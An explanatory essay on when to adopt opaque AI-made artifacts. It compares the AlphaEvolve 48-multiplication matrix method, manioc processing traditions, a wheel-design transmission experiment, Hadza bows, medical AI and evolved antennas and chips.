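# When to adopt AI-made designs, proofs and procedures that no human can explain

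## What it means to adopt something without knowing why it works

People have always used things they could not explain, and AI systems now produce more of them. An *artifact* here is anything that people can copy and use apart from its maker, such as a design, proof, program, treatment or procedure. Its *working rationale* is the explanation of why it works, from which users can tell which parts matter and when it will stop working. An artifact is *opaque* when its users cannot reconstruct that explanation, even if they can inspect every part. AI systems write software, design circuits and help produce proofs, and some of their output is opaque even to specialists. When it is responsible to adopt such artifacts is a practical question with conflicting answers.

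### Forty-eight multiplications

Matrix multiplication is an unusually clear example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so his method can be used at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For ordinary arithmetic, 49 remained the lowest known count for 56 years, until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program while an automatic scorer selects the better versions.

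Anyone can check that the method is right without trusting Google DeepMind. Strassen's smaller method illustrates the check. The top right entry of a 2×2 product should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen gets it by adding two of his seven products, a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. When the brackets are multiplied out, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and leave the correct entry. The larger method can be checked the same way, with more algebra. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) lists all 48 products of an equivalent version and comes with a script that does the expansion. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (Agarwal, 2026) checks a family of such versions on all 4,096 coefficients, one for each combination of an entry of the first matrix, an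 entry of the second and an entry of the result.

Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial. The gain comes from recursion. The method never swaps the order of two factors, so the sixteen "numbers" in each matrix can themselves be matrices. Cut a large matrix into 16 blocks, and one big multiplication becomes 48 multiplications of blocks a quarter as wide; cut those again, and so on down. Each time the width n grows fourfold, the count of multiplications grows 48-fold, which makes it n to the power log₄48 ≈ 2.792. Strassen's method gives log₄49 ≈ 2.807. For matrices 1,024 wide, five levels of recursion take about 255 million multiplications against 282 million for Strassen and 1.07 billion for the school method. (Novikov and colleagues mention other methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications, but those do not work on blocks, so they bring no such gain.)

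### Knowing that, knowing how, knowing why

The expansion gives knowledge *that* the method works. It is as secure as knowledge gets, and it leaves two other kinds of knowledge untouched.

A user also has to know *how* to run the method. Each of the 48 products multiplies two sums, which have to be computed first. Computed naively from the published coefficients, the version of Dumas and colleagues would take 1,216 additions and scalings at each step. They reduced this to 315 by reusing partial sums. In October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reached 204 with an equivalent set of products. These counts determine whether the method is worth using. Going by only the leading terms of the published formulas for operation counts, the 315-operation version beats Strassen–Winograd, the standard refinement of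 Strassen's method, only for matrices wider than about 10¹⁷, far wider than any used in practice. The 204-operation version beats it from a width of about a million. Variants that first re-encode the matrices lower that threshold to perhaps 4,500, not counting the operations needed for re-encoding. The method was correct from the start, but making it even potentially useful took well over a year of human work.

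There has been real progress towards explaining why 48 multiplications are enough. Meyer's blog essay, *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why*, is therefore now a little too strong in claiming that neither AlphaEvolve nor the people who built it can explain this. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found that certain changes of coordinates merely shuffle the 48 products among themselves. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists 64 of these symmetries. Applying half of them to one "seed" product produces 16 of the 48, and applying the same half to a second seed produces the other 32. Two products and a rule can thus replace the list of 48. But the symmetries themselves remain unexplained. The same paper says of the symmetry groups of this and several older methods, including Strassen's, that "their structural origins remain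 unclear".

Li, Wang and Hu (2026) showed in *Substitution and quotient of the isotropy group action* that there are infinitely many inequivalent methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, all with rational coefficients. For 2×2 matrices, every method with seven multiplications is Strassen's in different coordinates. It is not known whether 47 multiplications are enough for 4×4 matrices. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, an entry in a list of unsolved problems, reports that few people think 48 is the minimum, and warns that somebody might reach 47 with more computing power alone and learn no mathematics from it.

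### What goes missing with the rationale

A user who understands why an artifact works can tell which steps are safe to drop, where it will fail and how to repair it. The matrix method shows what it is like to work without that understanding, and also that users seldom lack it entirely.

The first question is whether the method can drop a step. Removing any one of the 48 products makes the answer wrong, but a different arrangement might still need fewer. Agarwal proved, for one rational version, that any shorter method must discard at least 13 of the 48 terms, so getting to 47 from that version means replacing more than a quarter of it. The method fits on three pages, but proving this took exhaustive computer checks and some heavy algebra.

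The rational version divides by two, so it clearly fails in arithmetic where halving is impossible, such as arithmetic modulo 2. Rounding errors are a less obvious problem. Computers store most numbers inexactly, so two methods that give identical results in exact arithmetic can accumulate errors at different rates, which the expansion check does not detect. A later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), offers a more accurate variant, but it uses more operations than the version with the fewest.

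Partial understanding was most clearly useful for repair. AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers even to multiply real matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic looked for a change of coordinates that would remove them. Because they knew the method's symmetries, they only had to make the change work for the two seeds and four generating symmetries, and the other products followed. They could fix the method without knowing why 48 multiplications are enough, but the repair would have been harder, perhaps impossible, if they hadn't known how its parts were related. A user may need only as much understanding as the next repair requires.

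All this happened where mistakes do little harm and anyone can detect them by multiplying out and comparing the result with a definition. Nobody can check a drug or a turbine blade that way.

### Opaque artifacts and opaque models

People also call AI models opaque in a different sense, meaning that nobody can fully trace why a neural network gave a particular output. An opaque model can still produce a readable artifact. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, describes a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. Language models wrote the rule, but it is simple code, and the company cites its readability as one reason for using it. Conversely, a patient reader may be able to confirm every line of a proof that nobody understands as a whole.

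The matrix result contains both cases. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, and that program found the 48 products. Novikov and colleagues print the changes made to the program over 15 successive mutations, and a programmer can follow them. One adds random noise to keep the search from getting stuck, and another penalises coefficients that stray from whole and half numbers. So an opaque model wrote a program that people can read, but mathematicians are still trying to explain the method it found. They can learn from the program how the search went, but not why a method with 48 products exists.

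For someone deciding whether to adopt an AI-made artifact, whether people can explain the artifact matters more than whether they can explain the model that made it, because the artifact stays in use after the model is gone. The distinction disappears only when the artifact is itself a neural network, such as a model that reads X-rays in a hospital.

### Grounds for relying on something unexplained

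Without a rationale, a user needs some other ground for confidence, and the possible grounds have names that recur throughout the debate.

A *specification* is the exact statement of what an artifact is supposed to do or prove. For the matrix method, it is that the output equals AB for all 4×4 matrices A and B, with at most 48 multiplications. Most specifications are harder to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who worked with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering constraints they had not known they needed to state. Meeting a specification also guarantees only the properties it includes. The matrix specification leaves out additions and rounding error, which is where the later problems arose.

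A *certificate* is a record, such as a formal proof, that lets a simple program confirm that an artifact meets its specification. The list of 48 products is its own certificate, because expanding it is mechanical. Other results need a separate certificate. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) presents a method for multiplying 3×3 matrices and a machine-checked proof that the method works in any number system with the usual rules of addition and multiplication. Anyone relying on a certificate must still trust the checking program and the definitions it uses, which together are called the *trusted base*.

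*Performance evidence* comes from tests and use, without any explanation of how something works. For example, when Google announced its scheduling rule, the rule had been running for over a year and had recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. This is good evidence about Google's data centres during that time, but weaker evidence about other data centres, or about the same ones under a different load.

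*Selection* is the process in which people or machines keep and spread some practices and drop others, whether or not anyone knows why the ones they keep do better. AlphaEvolve uses selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that "mimics natural selection", in which a language model makes altered copies of the better programs and an evaluator scores the copies.

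### Why cultural evolution is relevant

People chose methods that worked without knowing why long before computers. Communities that eat bitter manioc, a poisonous root, have for generations followed a laborious procedure that makes it safer, without knowing the chemistry behind it. As Meyer recalls, James Lind showed in 1747 that citrus fruit cures scurvy, but the explanation, vitamin C, came almost two hundred years later.

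Cultural evolution is the study of how practices change as people copy, alter and abandon them. According to Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, researchers have described mathematically how selection changes the mix of variants in a population. They also run experiments in which people pass on techniques they do not understand. This work is the closest thing we have to a body of evidence on whether the unexplained practices that survive are good ones, how accurately people copy them, and what happens when someone leaves out a step.

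Some of these researchers now use the term *machine culture* for culture that machines mediate or generate. They claim that intelligent machines change which cultural variants arise, how those variants pass between people, and which ones last. Guilbeault and colleagues likewise treat AI as a cultural technology with its own dynamics, whose effects can't be predicted from how well it imitates people. This is a reason to be cautious about the parallel with tradition. Generations of people ate the manioc and experienced the effects, whereas the 48 multiplications only had to satisfy a scoring function, which is a much narrower test, though an exact one in this case.

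Four positions on adoption draw on these grounds:

- Copy what has survived long use, idle-looking steps included, because a practice that many generations kept has probably passed tests that nobody wrote down.
- Rely on tests and limited release: adopt an artifact once trials show that it works, start small, and watch for harm.
- Rely on a machine-checked proof: adopt an artifact once a simple program has confirmed that it meets an exact specification, whoever or whatever made it.
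- Require human understanding first, and hold off until somebody can say why the artifact works, at least where failure would be serious.

These standards already lead to different conclusions about the matrix method. It is a year and a half old, too new to have a long record of use. The algebraic proof shows that it is correct for every input, which no number of tests could do, but its speed and rounding errors would have to be tested on a real machine. Strictly requiring understanding would keep the method out of use until somebody explains the symmetries, which seems excessive when anyone can check it by multiplying out brackets.

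## The case for copying practices that have survived long use

The best-known argument for keeping steps that nobody can explain comes from Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, in his book *The Secret of Our Success*. His main example is manioc (cassava), a starchy root whose "bitter" varieties can release enough cyanide to kill. Amazonian societies have relied on these varieties for thousands of years, yet show no evidence of chronic cyanide poisoning. Henrich thinks they avoided poisoning by copying their elders' full procedure for preparing the root, and that a cook who trusted her own judgement about which steps matter would have done worse.

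### How manioc poisons people, and how they make it safe

Manioc root produces hydrogen cyanide when something breaks its cells, such as an insect or a grater. Intact cells hold linamarin, a sugar compound containing cyanide, in their storage compartments, and linamarase, an enzyme that splits linamarin, in their walls. When the two mix, linamarase cuts off the sugar, and the rest breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and the review *Tropical Plantains, Tubers, and Roots* puts the lethal dose at 0.5 to 3.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Smaller amounts eaten over years aggravate iodine deficiency, which causes goitre, and can permanently damage the nerves, as in the paralytic disease konzo.

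Farmers have reason to grow bitter manioc, even though it is poisonous. Its cyanide protects it against pests, and it produces well even in poor soil. The Tukanoans, an indigenous people of the Colombian Amazon, mostly grow bitter manioc although they could grow milder varieties. In a comparison covering ten of their gardens and a control garden, the high-cyanide plants gave a larger harvest than the milder ones.

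Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily. A cook can therefore get rid of nearly all of it by breaking the cells, giving the enzyme time to work, and then washing, pressing or heating the mash. The order matters a great deal. Boiling a root whole destroys the linamarase before it has reached the linamarin, which stays in the food until bacteria in the gut split it. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half of the cyanide or more. (Results vary. In a table in FAO's *Toxic substances and antinutritional factors*, 20 minutes of boiling removed 88% from sweet roots, but those had very little to start with.)

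Henrich describes the Tukanoan procedure in a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre to stand for two more days before baking them. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide after each stage and found that it fell every time, until hardly any was left. Amazonian methods typically remove 97–99% of it. Resting the mash before baking makes chemical sense, because the enzyme in the raw mash can presumably go on working, which it could not do after baking.

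Figures from Brazil show how cyanide can fall from stage to stage, though they don't come from the Tukanoans. In *Quantificação de cianeto total nas etapas de processamento das farinhas de mandioca*, Chisté, Cohen and colleagues (2010) made two kinds of manioc flour in a laboratory, using the methods of rural flour houses in the state of Pará. For "water flour" they soaked the peeled roots for four days before grinding, pressing and roasting them. For "dry flour" they skipped the soak. Both batches came from the same bitter variety, harvested a month apart.

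| Stage | Water flour (mg cyanide per kg) | Dry flour (mg cyanide per kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peeled root | 321 | 160 |
| After 24 hours' soaking | 297 | no soak |
| After 48 hours | 224 | no soak |
| After 72 hours | 97 | no soak |
| After 96 hours | 64 | no soak |
| Ground | 50 | 149 |
| Pressed | 36 | 68 |
| Roasted flour | 9 | 5 |

Both methods cut the concentration by about 97%, and both flours ended up below the 10 mg/kg that the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code, allows in manioc flour. The concentration falls little on the first day of soaking and mostly on the second and third. A cook who stopped after 48 hours would have roots at 224 mg/kg instead of 64. If grinding, pressing and roasting then removed the same share as before, her flour would end up at about 31 mg/kg, three times the limit. This is an extrapolation, since Chisté and colleagues did not test a shorter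 soak.

### Why a sensible cook would go wrong

Henrich asks readers to imagine a Tukanoan mother who decides to think for herself about how to prepare manioc, a task that takes women about a quarter of their day. She concludes that the purpose of the traditional procedure is to remove the bitter taste, tries leaving out steps, and finds that a much shorter version also removes it. Nobody falls ill at first, and she has more time for her children. Years or decades later, her family begins to show symptoms of chronic poisoning.

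The mother reasons sensibly. She forms a hypothesis, tests it and gets a clear result, but her test cannot detect the most important harm. She would notice a bad taste or stomach trouble within hours. But most people who eat badly processed manioc feel fine for a long time, and goitre and nerve damage take years to appear. By then she would have trouble tracing them to a change in her cooking. People who follow an effective tradition also have little evidence of the harm it prevents. The mother has probably never seen a case of cyanide poisoning, because everyone around her follows the full procedure.

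Tasting cassava seems to be quite a good way to tell dangerous roots from milder ones, but much less useful for telling whether the last traces of toxin have gone. In *Bitter taste in cassava roots correlates with cyanogenic glucoside levels*, researchers asked 28 farmers to predict and score the bitterness of roots they grew, then measured the toxin. The farmers were good at this. Varieties they called "cool" averaged 29 mg/kg and those they called "bitter" averaged 153. But some "cool" roots reached 123, and even the average "cool" root held nearly three times the concentration that the Codex allows in flour. The comparison is rough because fresh roots contain a lot of water, but drying would concentrate whatever toxin remained.

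This supports Henrich, though one detail of his argument looks doubtful. He writes that a cook who simply boiled her bitter manioc would remove or reduce the bitterness and escape the immediate symptoms. If boiling leaves half of the toxin, and the toxin causes the bitterness, then a root that started at 321 mg/kg would still hold about 160, as much as the average root that farmers call bitter, and the cook would probably notice the taste. The story would be more convincing if she grated and washed the roots properly and skipped only the wait. Either version is a thought experiment, as Henrich does not present her as a recorded case.

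Henrich argues that selection among families and communities can build protective steps into a tradition even when individuals can't learn which steps protect them. People tend to imitate neighbours who are healthy, successful and respected, and they copy a whole way of doing things at once. A family that processes its manioc thoroughly will, on average, stay healthier and attract more imitators, even if nobody works out which of its habits made the difference. Over many generations, this could preserve a step that no single cook had any reason to value. The tradition has in effect been tested over whole lifetimes in thousands of households, far more than one cook could test at home in a few weeks.

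For this to work, households must differ in what they do, those differences must affect their health or success, and imitators must copy even the parts that look useless. Henrich argues that natural selection disposed people to copy in this way, and he cites experiments on *overimitation*, the copying of steps that visibly do nothing towards the goal. He concludes that people often do better to trust what they have inherited over their own understanding. A more modest claim is enough for advice about adoption. When a procedure is old and its users bear the consequences of getting it wrong, failing to see what a step does is poor evidence that it does nothing.

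### Perhaps the bread just tastes better

On Henrich's account, people must take the last stage of the procedure on faith, because nobody could notice what it achieves. Mercier and Morin suggest a simpler explanation in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. They emailed Dufour, who replied that the resting stage lets the mash ferment, which gives the bread a more sourdough-like taste and a better texture. Tukanoans strongly prefer bread made this way, and people often remarked on how well a particular woman made hers.

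The earlier steps don't require faith either. They remove most of the cyanide, and with it the bitterness and the risk of sudden sickness, so anyone who skips them soon notices the difference. They also involve the hard work, whereas resting the mash is, as Dufour put it, "costly in time, but not effort". The Tukanoan woman therefore spends much of her day on work with an obvious benefit, then waits two days for better bread, which is no stranger than leaving dough to rise.

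Mercier and Morin's criticism leaves part of Henrich's argument intact. The Tukanoans did not know about linamarin, yet their procedure removes it more thoroughly than their own reasons for following it would require. Mercier and Morin cast doubt on the psychological claim that people keep such a procedure going only by copying it uncritically. An adopter mainly cares whether the old procedure contains useful information that its users lack, and the two sides hardly disagree about that.

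Henrich also has a reply, because he thinks people inherit tastes along with techniques. Chilli peppers cause pain and babies reject them, but children who grow up among chilli eaters learn to love them. Henrich connects this with a survey by two biologists, Jennifer Billing and Paul Sherman, of 4,578 traditional recipes from around the world. They found that the most common spices are also the most effective against bacteria, and that cooks in hotter countries use more of them. If the spices do protect people from spoiled food, people are protecting themselves by eating what they like. Mercier and Morin grant that the sour Tukanoan bread could work the same way, with each generation letting the mash stand because everyone else did and coming to like the result.

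They propose baking bread from rested and unrested mash and testing whether people from many cultures prefer the rested kind. A consistent preference among outsiders would mean that taste alone could have preserved the resting stage. Indifference would suggest that the Tukanoans learned their preference from the tradition. Neither result would fully explain why a cook today waits two days, since even a learned taste is a reason to wait. To find out, someone would have to offer Tukanoan cooks a quicker way to get the same flavour and texture. Cooks who care about the bread would probably accept it, while those who follow tradition for its own sake would probably refuse.

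If people keep the resting stage because of taste, it protects them only as long as good taste and low cyanide go together. They would also accept a shortcut that reproduced the flavour but left the cyanide in. The matrix methods had a similar gap, because the search for fewer multiplications did not account for rounding error.

Other parts of manioc processing may also have begun for reasons unrelated to poison. Chisté and colleagues report a suggestion that people first soaked the roots to soften them for primitive graters. *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*, a review of how people and manioc have adapted to each other, discusses the more radical idea that people started by grating and drying mild manioc, because fresh roots rot quickly and flour keeps. This processing also removed cyanide, so farmers would no longer have needed to avoid toxic plants, and the hardier,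 more poisonous varieties would have spread. The idea is unproven, partly because nobody has established how the bitter and sweet varieties are related.

The same review gives a reason to doubt that the procedure alone explains the Amazonians' good health. Several African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, yet chronic poisoning is a problem in parts of Africa and almost unknown in Amazonia. Diet may explain part of the difference, because the body needs sulphur from protein to neutralise leftover cyanide, and many Amazonian communities eat a lot of fish. A newcomer who copied every step of the Tukanoan recipe but ate little protein might therefore miss part of what keeps the Tukanoans well.

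### A wheel that got faster while nobody learned why

The manioc example shows at most that people can *preserve* a good procedure without understanding it. It is hard to learn from history whether they can also improve one, because the early versions are lost. Researchers in Lille, France, tried to observe such improvement in an experiment published in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each, and rolled it down a sloping track about a metre long. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which makes 20,736 different wheels. The task was to find a fast one.

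The wheel's speed depends only on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Weights close to the axle lower the moment of inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Weights that put the centre of mass high and towards the front give the wheel a better start, because they fall as it begins to turn. Moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best wheels balance the two effects.

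The participants, most of them students, formed 14 *transmission chains* of five people, in which each person learned from the one before, as successive generations do. Everyone had five attempts, and everyone after the first person in each chain could see the previous participant's last two wheels and their speeds. Pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so participants had a reason to leave good wheels behind. Afterwards, they all took a test of understanding in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass.

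On their last attempt, the first people in the chains built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, and the fifth people built wheels that averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Four handovers therefore cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25 and closed roughly 70% of the gap to the optimum. The average score for understanding did not improve, at 4.60 out of 10 at the start and 4.47 at the end, a little better than guessing.

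The researchers then ran another 14 chains of five people, in which participants could also write down a theory of up to 340 characters, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when…", and pass it on with their wheels. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Understanding again barely changed, although the last people in these chains scored slightly higher than their counterparts in the chains without theories.

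Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 got a theory about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 18 got something irrelevant, and only six got a theory that covered both real factors. The theories changed what people tried. Those given a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover what an off-centre weight does. They scored better on the inertia questions and worse on the others. People given a theory about the centre of mass showed the reverse pattern. Participants without any theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same uneven knowledge, which suggests that the narrower search caused it.

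The experiment mostly tested bad explanations, written by people who had seen the wheel roll only a few times, so it does not show that explanations are useless. The six people who inherited a full theory built compact, asymmetrical wheels, the right kind, but six are too few to show how much a good explanation helps.

The researchers point out that participants strongly favoured wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or in the upper front quarter, where it helps, rather than searching at random. These hunches must have sped up the search. Someone can have a useful feel for a device and still fail a test on how it works. It is unclear where the hunches came from, though a background in physics or engineering made no difference to the test scores. The role of these hunches fits Mercier and Morin's view of manioc, in which people's own perceptions and preferences explain much of what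 Henrich credits to faith.

The bigger difficulty is that participants learned immediately after each attempt how fast the wheel had rolled, or that it had not rolled down at all. Manioc is interesting because its most serious harm is slow and hard to trace. The wheel experiment is therefore good evidence that unexplained improvements can build up where results are quick and measurable, but it gives little evidence about whether selection can keep a step whose benefit appears after twenty years.

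Henrich goes further than the wheel results and suggests that an explanation can sometimes destroy a practice that works. Naskapi hunters in Labrador used to heat the shoulder blade of a caribou over coals and read the cracks as a map of where to hunt. Caribou learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter does best to be unpredictable, and people are bad at that. The cracks were probably close to random. A hunter who learned that bones can't predict anything would be likely to drop the ritual and go back to his favourite spots. This is a conjecture, and testing it would mean comparing the catches of hunters who did and did not use the bones. Even if it is right, the damage comes from an incomplete explanation, as with the wheel, because a hunter who also understood why randomness helps could throw dice instead.

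### Bows and the people who make them

Students with an unfamiliar wheel differ greatly from skilled people using a technology they depend on. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived for several months with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, to find out how well bow-makers understand their bows, and published the study with Robert Boyd in 2021. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys as young as three begin making their own by imitating their elders. A bow is hard to design because nearly every change that improves one property makes another worse.

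Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked how small changes would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. For example, they asked whether a stronger pull makes the arrow faster, slower or neither, and asked the same about a greater distance between the string and the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with findings from engineering studies and experiments.

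The bow-makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men understood the trade-offs no better than younger ones, so a lifetime of making and shooting bows apparently doesn't teach the rest. There was also no sign that a few experts understood the bow while everyone else copied them.

The interviews may understate what bow-makers know, because a craftsman may adjust a bow correctly by feel and still give the wrong answer to an abstract question about it. They also cover only today's bow-makers. The people who first arrived at the design may have understood more, and later makers may have kept the design but lost the reasons for it. The study shows that people can make and pass on an excellent bow with partial understanding, but it doesn't show that the bow evolved without any understanding.

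One view is that people produce technology by reasoning about cause and effect, and another is that they accumulate it by copying what works. Harris argues that the two are compatible, because the Hadza had causal knowledge of some features of their bows but not of others. This finding is more useful to an adopter than total ignorance would have been. It means that users of an old technology can often explain some of its features, and that the features they can't explain need not be arbitrary.

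### How much weight a long record can bear

The case for copying is strongest when someone wants to shorten an old procedure. Suppose an AI system proposes cutting a third of the steps from a long-established routine in a factory or hospital. If the routine is meant to prevent slow or rare harm, a few good weeks with the shorter version are weak evidence that it is safe, and the same kind of evidence misled Henrich's imaginary mother. Her mistake is a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to drop a step, and to make that burden heavier the later the harm would appear.

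The same reasoning gives much less support for adopting a new artifact. A method that an AI system produced last year hasn't been tested by generations of users, however well it scored. Copying it exactly is still sensible for anyone who can't tell which parts matter, but the copy is only as well tested as the original.

Deference also takes the Tukanoans hours of work every day, and people cannot tell from a long record which steps are necessary. In the Brazilian study, soaking the roots for four days removed 80% of the cyanide. But the dry flour, made without soaking, lost 97% overall, the same as the soaked flour, because grinding, pressing and roasting can remove that much on their own. Somebody who relied only on tradition would have to keep whichever recipe she had inherited. Chisté and colleagues could see that both were safe because they had measured the cyanide.

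## The case for relying on tests and limited release

Supporters of testing argue that people may adopt any artifact without an explanation if careful measurements show that it works in the conditions in which they will use it. For example, a cook who can measure the cyanide in her flour does not need to know why each step of the recipe is there. Medicine has long relied on the same reasoning.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

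Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than half a century, though nobody is sure how it works. Doctors gave aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used drugs like these to argue against commentators who wanted hospitals to avoid neural networks whose diagnoses nobody can explain, even if the alternatives were less accurate. He said their standard suits structural engineering, where people know the relevant causes almost completely. Knowledge of the body is much patchier, he argued, so doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than they have for any theory of how it works.

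He supports this with cases in which doctors trusted a theory and patients suffered. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died more often. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never reach approval.

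London would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have established its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. One neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was true in its data because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Its developers turned to simpler models that they could read and correct. London thinks the network predicted deaths under ordinary care well, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care. That seems right, but an accuracy score could not have exposed this danger, since the predictions were accurate, and somebody had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognize it.

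Other philosophers object that a less accurate system may sometimes do patients more good if doctors can interpret it. A trial could settle that for a given system by comparing patients' health instead of the systems' accuracy. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against letting unexplained systems act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

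General anaesthesia may be an even better example for London's side than lithium. Surgeons have relied on it since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs produce unconsciousness, although they have identified some of the proteins involved. The anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure throughout and can change the dose within minutes. With lithium, the effective dose is close to the poisonous one, so doctors regularly measure its concentration in the blood. In both cases doctors know a great deal about how much to give and what can go wrong, which gives them much of the guidance they would get from knowing the mechanism.

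### How trials stand in for an explanation

An explanation of how a drug works would assure a doctor that the drug, and not something else, makes patients better. Random allocation can provide the same assurance. If researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, the two groups differ only by chance in age, diet, genes and factors nobody has thought of. If the treated group then does better by more than chance would allow, the drug must be responsible, even if nobody knows how it works.

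An explanation might also predict who will react badly to a drug. Trials are a weaker substitute for this kind of prediction, because they often exclude pregnant women and the very ill and are too small to reveal rare harms. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects after approval, when many more people take the drug, and can add a warning or withdraw it. However, these reports come without a control group for comparison.

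Philosophers call the general idea computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed it in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They started from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes the next cup more likely to be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

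Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures
- expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own

Unlike Goldman, they also want reasons for trusting each of these sources, and they admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

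On this view a high score is only part of the evidence. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 photographs it scored 0.954 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original score reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, however high the score. The labels recorded who had been convicted or was wanted by the police, and a difference between two collections of photographs need not hold for faces in general. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats reliability as a source of "defeasible reasons" to act on an output,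 which later evidence can overturn.

### An antenna that no expert would have drawn

Engineers have already accepted machine-designed hardware on the basis of measurements. In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites on its Space Technology 5 mission. They carried the first computer-evolved hardware in space, an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip.

Linden, Hornby and colleagues represented each candidate antenna as a list of instructions for building it from wire, such as "go forward this far" or "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how each would radiate, and the program kept and altered the antennas that scored best. Antennas scored worse if they reflected too much power back into the transmitter or if their signal was too weak at the required angles. Jason Lohn, a member of the team, told SpaceNews that they specified the performance they wanted and left the search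 to the computer, which took about ten hours to complete the initial design.

The team then built the antenna and measured it at NASA's Goddard centre, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. It met the mission's requirements. They also compared evolved antennas with a contractor's conventional design on a model of the satellite, which carries two antennas. Two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%.

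The antenna's designers claimed that experts would be unlikely to produce such a shape, not that nobody could understand it. The physics of radio waves is well known, and the simulator can use it to work out how almost any bent wire will behave. But there is still no explanation for these particular bends. The engineers also used theory when NASA changed the satellites' orbit, which meant the antenna had to send some signal straight up. They knew that the symmetry of their first design, which had four identical arms, cancels the signal in that direction. They therefore switched the search to single-armed antennas and had a new prototype within a month.

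More recently, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Princeton University used AI to design components for chips that handle very high radio frequencies, a task that normally takes years of human expertise. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, a neural network predicted how a given pattern of metal would transmit, reflect and radiate signals, while an evolutionary algorithm proposed new patterns. The team made a handful of the designs and found that they worked. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the project, said the structures look random and humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better than conventional ones.

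A radio component suits this approach well because its specification mostly lists things engineers can measure, and its response usually varies smoothly enough that measurements at many frequencies also indicate how it behaves between them. The system around it may be harder to test. Sengupta now directs a $10 million effort to design wireless chips with AI, and Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) includes self-driving cars among the uses of such chips. Bench measurements of a chip do not establish how often a car that depends on it will miss a pedestrian.

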